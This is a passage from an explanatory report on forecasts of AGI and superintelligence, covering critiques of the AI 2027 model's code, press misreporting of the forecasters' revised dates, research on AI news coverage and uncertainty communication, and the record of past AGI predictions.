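Some critics went through the forecast's code. In the task-length method, Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance that AI would improve faster than exponentially even before it began speeding up its own development. With exponential growth, the length of the tasks AI can do doubles at regular intervals, here every 4.5 months. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6.

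These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whatever task length it starts from.

Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was the ability to do ten-year tasks. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level from two starting points. It assumes 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out the forecast's other adjustments.

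| Longest task at the start | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Dividing the starting value by 60 billion adds more than 13 years to the steady forecast but only eight months to the faster one. Peter Johnson, who raised the problem on Reddit, told the team that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. When Johnson ran the full model with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved later, to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026.

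The team admitted it had programmed the faster trend in a "quick-and-dirty way". It replied that the curve was never meant to start from a sloth, because the reasons for expecting such a trend apply only to systems that already have some general skill. It also said it had relied more on the benchmark method, which this problem affects much less.

This is a fair defence of the formula, since many useful formulas give nonsense far from the data they were based on. But the insensitivity also matters at the real starting point. In the runs that used the faster trend, METR's measurement of what AI could do in 2025 had little effect on the date, although it was what made the forecast look empirical. The date depended much more on the 10%, for which there was very little evidence.

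A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym made this case at length in mid-2025. The forecasters had given most of their inputs a range but had fixed the 10%, one of the numbers that mattered most. METR's record then covered only 11 AI models, and the physicist drew two curves that fitted it about equally well. One went to infinity by 2030, while the other reached tasks a few months long by then.

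The review found other problems. Even the forecast's "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially, because the code also assumed that AI would speed up research. The write-up described fitting a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The team had also circulated a graph as its prediction, although the model had not produced it.

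Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for the faster trend. Lifland had already revised both methods in response to earlier feedback, which moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030 and extended the ranges to 2052 and 2095. Both men still considered the faster trend a serious possibility. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be easier for an AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, and that their forecast remained the best available. The physicist preferred to have no date and to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

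During this exchange, Lifland said the forecast had no prominent warning that many of its numbers were judgement calls because he worried that ordinary readers would take one to mean the forecast was useless. He acknowledged that this might be "motivated reasoning". In December 2025, he added a prominent warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The same update disclosed a bug in how the model estimated the amount AI would speed up research at each stage on the way to a superhuman coder. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the forecasters meant the halfway figure to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The mistake had made the median about nine months earlier.

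Another objection concerned the progress from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. The authors had estimated that this would take researchers about a hundred years without help from AI, but in the story it takes about one. The writer Steve Newman pointed out that this works only if every part of the research speeds up enormously, because a single slow part would hold up the rest. The team endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI better than the best human researchers could do everything they do, so no task would have to wait for a person. But Greenblatt accepted that experiments would still need computing power and that a shortage of it could be very important.

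### The January 2026 headlines

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, along with a website where visitors could change the model's assumptions. The new model gave later dates than the old one, and within days newspapers were reporting a delay.

*The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reprints the article, which is more careful than its headline. The article describes AI 2027 as a scenario and says in its first sentence that Kokotajlo now expects AI to take longer to code on its own. It reports that this milestone has moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The headline mentions neither milestone and applies the delay to the destruction of humanity,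 which happens in only one of the scenario's endings, in mid-2030.

The business magazine *Inc* went further in an article reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, superhuman coders have only just arrived by that month, and humanity survives for another three years even in the worse ending.

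*The Independent* wrote of a "doom timeline" in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, although the line under the headline correctly says that the date came from a model. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

Smaller outlets added their own mistakes. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) moves the "doomer scenario" to 2030 in its subheading but to 2034 in its text. It also changes *The Guardian*'s "mid-2030" to "mid-2030s", which is several years later.

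### What the authors said was wrong

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that named the outlets and sorted their mistakes into three kinds.

| Mistake | Guardian | Independent | Washington Post | Inc | Daily Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
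| Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

The list is lenient to *Inc*, whose article also gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's own forecast and sets it against 2027.

Comparing a mode with a median can create an apparent delay when nobody has changed their mind. The imaginary forecaster near the start of this report had a modal year of 2028 and a median at the end of 2031. A newspaper that printed the mode in April and the median in January would report a delay of more than three years in an unchanged forecast.

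The new figure in most of these reports came from the website, which showed a single run of the model with every setting at its median value. The result of such a run is not quite a median either, and it can differ a good deal from the median of many runs in which the settings vary. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. If both stages take their median of two years, the project takes four. But five of the nine possible combinations take ten years or more, so the project's median length is ten years.

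The settings were Lifland's, and he expected slower progress than Kokotajlo. The 2034 date appears to have come from these settings. It can't have been Lifland's own median for superintelligence, because his median for AGI, which should come first, was January 2035.

The authors accepted some of the blame. They called the comparison with the old modal year a mistake, but a "tricky" one to avoid, because they had not prominently displayed their earlier medians or their new modal year. On 22 November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer", without specifying how much longer. Reporters could have read this note in January. An explanation at the top left of the website identified whose settings it was using, and the team later switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

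A reporter who knew the scenario as "AI 2027" and saw 2034 on the new website would naturally have subtracted one year from the other. The authors could have prevented this by putting two comparable medians side by side. That excuses the subtraction, but not the other errors in the reports. The authors had never said they were confident of 2027, and the website gave no date for the end of humanity.

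### How far the medians had moved

The correction included a history of both men's median dates for AGI, by which they meant expert-level AI. The last row of the table adds their next update.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate on record | 2070 (in 2018) | 2060 (in 2021) |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
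| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The date given in the reports moved by seven years, but Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. The figures for the two medians treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the authors do.

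Part of the difference comes from comparing different milestones. In the story, AI learns to code at a superhuman level in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. A report that starts from 2027 and ends at a date for superintelligence counts that year as delay. The gap between the story's date for superintelligence and 2034 is only about six years, and even that figure compares a story about the most likely course of events with a single run using Lifland's settings.

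The reports were right that both men had moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo had said in November that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". So most of the shift in his forecast was already public before the new model came out, and in January he moved it less than half a year later still.

The 2025 delay was small compared with earlier changes in the opposite direction. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier, from about 2070, and between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's moved 29 years earlier. (The 2070 is approximate because the authors worked it out from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo had given for 2040.) A reader who heard only about the delay could easily conclude that such dates always move later.

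### The return to 2027

The forecasts soon began to move the other way. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

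On 2 April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, which for Kokotajlo reversed more than half of the two and a half years by which his median had moved later since April 2025.

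Specialist sites covered the reversal. AI Productivity left the milestone out of its headline. gentic.news used "AGI" in its headline, *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, but its article names the coding milestone and gives both dates. It isn't clear whether *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, *Inc* or the *Daily Mirror* reported the reversal.

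In July the team published *AI 2040*, whose title refers to a goal rather than a forecast. As Axios explained, the authors want governments and companies to slow AI research so that superintelligence doesn't arrive before 2040. A reader who knew only the two titles could reasonably think the forecast had slipped by another 13 years.

The August update made the dates slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project also admitted in the update that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its written materials implied that they did, but some of the authors had assumed that they did not. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that nobody would slow AI down. By the autumn Kokotajlo was addressing politicians as well as the public, and according to the AI Futures Project he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

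The January story was still circulating on 12 October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. Neither year had been his median at the time in question. The word "median" makes the claim sound more exact than the January reports, but they had at least attached 2034 to superintelligence rather than AGI. Voss dates the revision to January in the text, but the present-tense headline makes it look new, although Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier again in April.

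#### The November update

Four weeks later, the forecasters themselves put 2027 back in a headline. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

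The authors now all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. A company would rather have only this AI than only the best human research team in the world. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

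They reached these figures by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, while extending what AI company staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team's main model, limited to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The methods are not independent, since several rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own data.

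The authors acknowledged that the evidence had badly surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. They had some ideas about why the model had failed but no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and that it might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall result. After such a large error, the model might be wrong again, in either direction.

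The subtitle leaves out most of this. It hedges with "looks like", but readers have to open the post to find the probabilities and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The team had explained in January that it never confidently predicted 2027, but newspapers could quote its November subtitle word for word and still give the impression that it had.

Sceptics also oversimplified the forecast. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the 35% to 65% range accurately but then summarises it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". This summary omits the roughly even odds and replaces expert-level AI with superintelligence.

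Tadepalli's objections are better than the summary. METR measured how much AI was speeding up AI research, and people who expect a long wait mostly accept that this could happen. They doubt that an AI that excels at research will quickly master everything else, because other fields may need data that takes years to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that point. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a collection of reactions to the update, has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

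On 27 November, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel writes that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. A few paragraphs later, Patel writes that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

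## What studies show about AI coverage and its readers

The reports about AI 2027, the *Life* article and the *Time* cover drew attention because they got something wrong, so they can't show how often an ordinary news story misstates an AI forecast. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of articles about AI, but mostly to find out which subjects they cover and whether the tone is favourable. No published study appears to measure how often news stories drop the probability, the range or the conditions from a forecast. The closest evidence comes from health news, where researchers have followed claims from the scientific paper through the press release to the newspaper.

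### How often AGI comes up

Forecasts of AGI probably make up a small part of AI news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, including tone, sources and whether they looked to the past, present or future. Nine in ten articles dealt mainly with the present, and only five were entirely about the future. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were "almost absent", and articles that used them tended to criticise them. Disappointment that AI had not lived up to its promises was more common than grand promises.

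That year ended five months before ChatGPT launched. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Software labelled the role of AI, such as a source of danger, in each of about 49,000 sentences, and two people checked samples by hand. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch, and articles linked AI with danger more often.

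Even then, few headlines seem to have been about AGI. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, counted the words in 7,989 headlines from November 2022 to March 2023. The thirtieth most common word, "startup", appeared 169 times. "AGI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" are not among the top thirty, so none of them can have appeared in more than about 2% of the headlines. (The search looked for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT", so it may have missed some singularity stories.)

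Later samples of coverage are also mostly about present-day subjects. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) sorted 3,560 articles from 2023 and 2024 into 15 main topics. The largest was the use of AI at work, with 1,089 articles, and none was AGI or superintelligence. The Virginia Tech thesis *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) examined 300 randomly chosen articles from the same three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues used. The main themes in those articles included misinformation, regulation, jobs and whether the AI boom was a bubble.

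These results are reassuring about serious newspapers, but less reassuring about the outlets that printed the most misleading dates. Ryazanov and colleagues note that *The New York Times* is the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. The *Daily Mail*, which promised an "exact date" for the singularity, and the *Daily Mirror*, which promised to say "exactly how long is left", rarely appear in this research. Both are among Ryazanov's 18 sites, but that study did not code forecasts. A type of story that makes up 1% of AI coverage can also reach millions of people when total coverage has risen tenfold.

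### Tone, sources and an AI that can do anything

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed articles about AI in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. According to Karanouh's summary, the coverage was consistently two to three times more positive than negative. Hernandes and Corsi add that the number of articles about AI rose markedly from 2009, as did worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs.

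Most later researchers have also found a favourable tone. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found coverage in leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023 was more critical than its reputation suggests. The subtitle of *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

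Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as news. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a mostly neutral to positive tone in 24,827 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. But about one in eight of those articles (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute press releases and corporate news, and companies usually write favourably about their own products.

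A newspaper's tone is weak evidence of how it treats forecasts. An optimistic article about AI in hospitals may contain no dates, and the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" is hardly positive but still misreports the forecast.

The choice of sources matters more in coverage of superintelligence forecasts, because reporters have to get the date from someone. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles quoting only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion stressed benefits over costs. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted other people, and 12% among those that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted only interested parties were also almost four times as likely to say the future would be brighter as those that quoted only outsiders. Subject matter may explain part of this gap, since a reporter covering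 a product launch will naturally talk to the people launching it.

The coverage also relies on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts. If the same few people appear in many articles, a reader can easily mistake one person's forecast for several independent ones.

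#### Pseudo-artificial general intelligence

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue in *What to expect when you're expecting robots* that British news coverage may lead readers to expect something like AGI even when it never mentions it. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts encourage readers to see the world in a certain way. News outlets shaped expectations mainly through their choice of sources and by comparing AI with other things. This produced what they call a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem able to solve nearly any problem. No single program in these stories can do everything, but someone who reads on Monday that AI will help cure cancer and on Tuesday that it will fix the energy supply may come to think of "AI" as one very capable machine.

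Kaiser made a similar complaint about American news in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, written for Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism. He used the news database Media Cloud to compare how often different terms appeared in US national media between November 2020 and November 2023, and found that journalists usually just wrote "AI". Kaiser argues that readers then fill in the meaning from decades of films, so a story about a chatbot makes them think of AGI. He suggests that journalists write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence", whichever they mean.

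This is sensible advice, but the count doesn't show that readers are confused. An article can say "AI" throughout and still make clear that it is about a program that writes emails. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, an analysis of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, found that language making the machines sound human was present but neither dominant nor uniform. A close reading like Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's can show how a text might create an expectation, but finding out whether it did would require asking readers.

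### What nobody seems to have counted

Vicsek and colleagues' coding rules did not capture lost uncertainty. The coders recorded a benefit or cost in the same way whether the article called it possible or certain, and made an exception only when the article called it unlikely. That suited a study of tone, but it treats "AI could transform medicine" and "AI will transform medicine" as the same statement, and forecasts lose their uncertainty through this kind of change.

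Two more recent studies have other aims. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three main debates: how people build AI, what kind of mind it has, and how people should use it, including whether to slow its development. The timing of AGI is not one of the three, though it affects the last. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classifies headlines by time and tone, but this doesn't show whether a headline about the future includes the odds.

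Adamczewski checked which dates academic articles took from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This is the closest thing to a tally of how the media report such forecasts, but it covers scholars rather than reporters. Two of the seven headlines compared earlier about Paul Christiano's takeover warning gave numerical odds, but seven hand-picked headlines are not a representative sample.

A proper study would be fairly easy. Researchers could take forecasts available in full, such as those from Metaculus or the AI Futures Project, and collect every news story about each one. Two people could then check separately whether each story's headline and text kept the probability, the range, the milestone and any conditions. A group at Cardiff University has used this method for health news.

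### Where health news loses its caveats

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 newspaper and online stories that followed. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's. For example, a story would count as exaggerated if it said that wine causes stress when the paper reported that people under stress drink more wine.

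Each of three kinds of exaggeration appeared in about a third or more of the press releases, and the news stories mostly followed the releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Press releases with it, 2011 | Stories with it if the release had it, 2011 | Stories with it if the release did not, 2011 | If the release had it, 2014–15 | If the release did not, 2014–15 |
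|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a correlation into a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Giving stronger advice than the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The first study's sample had 92 stories about correlations from exaggerated press releases and 169 from accurate ones. At the rates in the table, about 75 of the 92 and about 30 of the 169 were exaggerated. So for roughly seven in ten stories that overstated a cause, the university's press release had done the same. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve the press releases about their work.

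The result for advice did not replicate in the second study, probably because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. If a paper linked chocolate to better health and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

These comparisons also can't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may misread some papers in the same way. To test whether press releases affect the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). They suggested changes to randomly chosen press releases before publication. Some suggestions matched the wording of the headline and main claim to the evidence, and others added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The trial covered 312 press releases and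 2,257 news stories.

The randomised results were modest. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording, and 52% when they hadn't. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested adding them and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that the press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many had already started writing more cautiously, so the two groups of press releases ended up much alike.

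The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues compared press releases by their actual content. When the release included a statement about cause and effect, usually a caveat, 20% of stories included one too. When it didn't, fewer than 1% did. This comparison is no longer randomised, but reporters seem unlikely to add such statements unprompted. Even when the release supplied the statement, four in five stories left it out.

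The source of a claim strongly influences whether a caveat reaches the public, but newsrooms still remove most of the caveats they receive. Headlines are even further from the source, because they are usually written by a sub-editor rather than the reporter who read the press release.

#### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers may fear that a cautious press release will get less coverage. Neither of the first two British studies found a clear difference, though both were too small to rule out a modest one. In the trial, 66% of press releases with a statement about cause and effect led to news coverage, compared with 52% of those without. By contrast, a Dutch study of 129 press releases, which Bratton and colleagues cite, found that exaggerated releases were one and a half times as likely to make the news.

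Press offices may also respond to criticism. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of overstated press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the Cardiff group's findings received wide publicity. The samples were small, and the fall may have had other causes.

#### How far this applies to AI forecasts

The percentages from health news don't apply to AI coverage. Many AI forecasts have no scientific paper behind them, and the forecaster may run a company that needs investors. Also, a health story usually has one finding to report correctly, while a forecast has a milestone, a range of dates, a probability and often a condition.

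But the pattern matches some of the AI cases. Translated and Anthropic both left out important qualifications before any reporter was involved, whereas AI 2027 included ranges that newspapers dropped. A forecaster who wants the public to see the uncertainty should therefore put it in the sentence that reporters are most likely to quote, as Shane Legg did.

### Whether readers mind uncertainty

Forecasters and editors might leave out uncertainty because they expect readers to trust them less if they include it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Their five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, had 5,780 participants in total. Some read a plain figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, while others read the same figure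 with a numerical range or a sentence saying it was uncertain.

People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from the verbal version, a vague warning that, unlike a range, didn't show readers how wrong the number might be.

Caveats don't seem to bore readers either. In separate experiments that Adams and colleagues cite, people who saw a caveat in a science story were just as interested in the story, though they thought the researchers were less confident.

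In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about expert disagreement often had negative effects, while giving them error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive ones. Disagreement may therefore be harder to report without losing trust, which matters for AI because researchers' forecasts differ by decades.

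All of this evidence should be applied to AGI with some caution. Van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty about existing facts, such as how many people had migrated, not about events that may never happen. Readers could also see a range from 2026 to 2164 less as honesty than as a sign that the forecaster has nothing to say. Even so, a reader who trusts a date less after seeing that range has understood the forecast correctly.

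#### Words, numbers and headlines

Reporters usually express doubt with words such as "could" and "may". Readers notice the difference between a flat claim and a hedged one, but in research that Bratton and colleagues describe, they did not consistently distinguish between kinds of hedge, such as "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". That suggests readers of "AGI could arrive by 2026" learn that the date is uncertain, but not whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

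Readers understand probabilities better when they see numbers as well as words. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the terms that the UN's climate panel uses, such as "very likely", on people in 24 countries. On average, readers took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. Since this research was about forecasts and probabilities, it probably applies better to AI than the work on health claims does. An editor could apply it by replacing "could arrive by 2026" with "a 10% chance by 2026", which is hardly longer.

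A misleading headline can leave readers with the wrong impression even when the correct figure appears further down the page. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues had people read articles under headlines that were misleading but not strictly false. The headlines affected what people remembered and the conclusions they drew, even though the articles contained the information they needed. Ecker and colleagues suggest that a headline steers how people read the rest, and that they then struggle to revise their first impression. Many people on social media see only the headline, so they miss any clarification in the article.

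No experiment seems to have tested this with AGI dates. If the effect is similar, *The Guardian*'s accurate account of Daniel Kokotajlo's new forecast did less to correct the headline about humanity's destruction than its editors might hope.

### When the public expects AGI

Recent figures comparing the public with experts on the same question are hard to find, and the clearest comparison is several years old. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, used a very similar definition, and the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060.

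The public expected the machines about 32 years sooner than AI researchers did. The two questions differed slightly, because researchers had to compare machines with people paid to do each task, who are presumably better at it than average. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A figure near 50% may also mean that many respondents had no idea and chose the middle of the scale.

Since then, expert forecasts have moved towards the public's date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a substantial shift over five years, from the middle of the century towards the near term. The public's forecasts may have moved too. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, the median American expected *sentient* AI within five years, though a machine could be highly intelligent without feeling anything. The Forecasting Research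 Institute already compares its experts' forecasts with the public's, so it is well placed to update the comparison for AGI.

#### Why the gap doesn't show that the media caused it

People may have based their early dates on films, company advertising or a general sense that computers improve quickly, rather than on headlines like those in the *Daily Mail*. The 2018 survey came years before most of those headlines, and the American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied hardly mentioned AGI even in 2021 and 2022.

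Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, examine more directly whether exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's numerical estimates of AI development and with their attitudes. They start from cultivation theory, which holds that people who see a great deal of something in the media gradually come to believe that the world is like that.

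A link between reading AI news and expecting AGI sooner could arise in several ways. The news might change readers' expectations, but people who already expect AGI soon also have more reason to read about it. Someone who works with AI every day may follow the news and also expect AGI soon because of what the software can do. Comparing changes over time doesn't show whether coverage changed expectations either. When a much better model comes out, newspapers write more about AGI and the public expects it sooner, but both would be reacting to the model.

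Inferring media influence from timing alone could easily mislead. Experts' forecast dates moved much closer in the same years that coverage of AI rose sharply, but few people would conclude that newspaper headlines had changed researchers' minds.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see one of two headlines about Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, "Human-level AI could be here by 2026" or "A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2026", or no headline. They could then ask all the readers when they expect human-level AI, and ask again a month later to see whether any difference lasted.

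## How the dated forecasts, and the dismissals, have turned out

Some readers will ignore an AGI date however carefully an editor words it, because so many earlier dates have passed without AGI arriving. Critics often generalize from this, arguing that AI forecasts have always been wrong and that people should discount the latest ones too.

The first half of the rule is nearly true, but it proves little. Nobody had built a human-level machine by 2000, so every forecast of one for an earlier year had to fail, whether the machine arrives in 2030, in 2130 or never. Herbert Simon was wrong to expect a computer chess champion by 1967, and anyone who said that such forecasts always failed was right for the next 30 years, until a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

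"Always" is also an exaggeration. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, 42% expected to wait more than 50 years for a machine with adult human intelligence, and they have been right so far.

The critics have a better argument if they say that experts have shown no skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, so we learn very little from their predictions. Two researchers tested this claim in 2012.

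### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the predictions from the literature. Of the 257, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. People with relevant expertise made 62 of those, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

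Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year. He used the midpoint of any range, and the year itself when a forecaster gave a 50% chance by that year. A few people dated only a lesser system or a superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged.

The experts' dates disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. But 21 of their 62 forecasts (34%) put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing detectable to the guesses of amateurs.

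Forecasts may cluster around 20 years because that is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the researcher's career. The data support this only weakly, because two-thirds of the experts chose another period. Recent forecasts from company leaders don't fit the pattern either, since Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg now expect AGI within about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still fits, with a conditional median 24 years away.

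Newer forecasts' resemblance to failed ones is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. A 20-year forecast from 1970 and one from 2010 look identical on a graph of waiting times, but the second isn't due until 2030.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the predictions did not fit the law.

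Evidence against the Maes-Garreau law doesn't fully answer Michael Shermer's complaint that prophets place the great event within their own lifetimes. A 30-year-old's forecast of AI in 20 years counts against the law because the date falls decades before the forecaster's likely death, but the forecaster still expects to live to see it.

#### What the single years leave out

Armstrong had to simplify the forecasts to compare them, but this removed their uncertainty, much as a headline would. Under his rule, Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which has passed, although the range has not ended. John McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" becomes 2229. The results therefore show how much the forecasters disagreed, but not whether each had allowed enough room for error.

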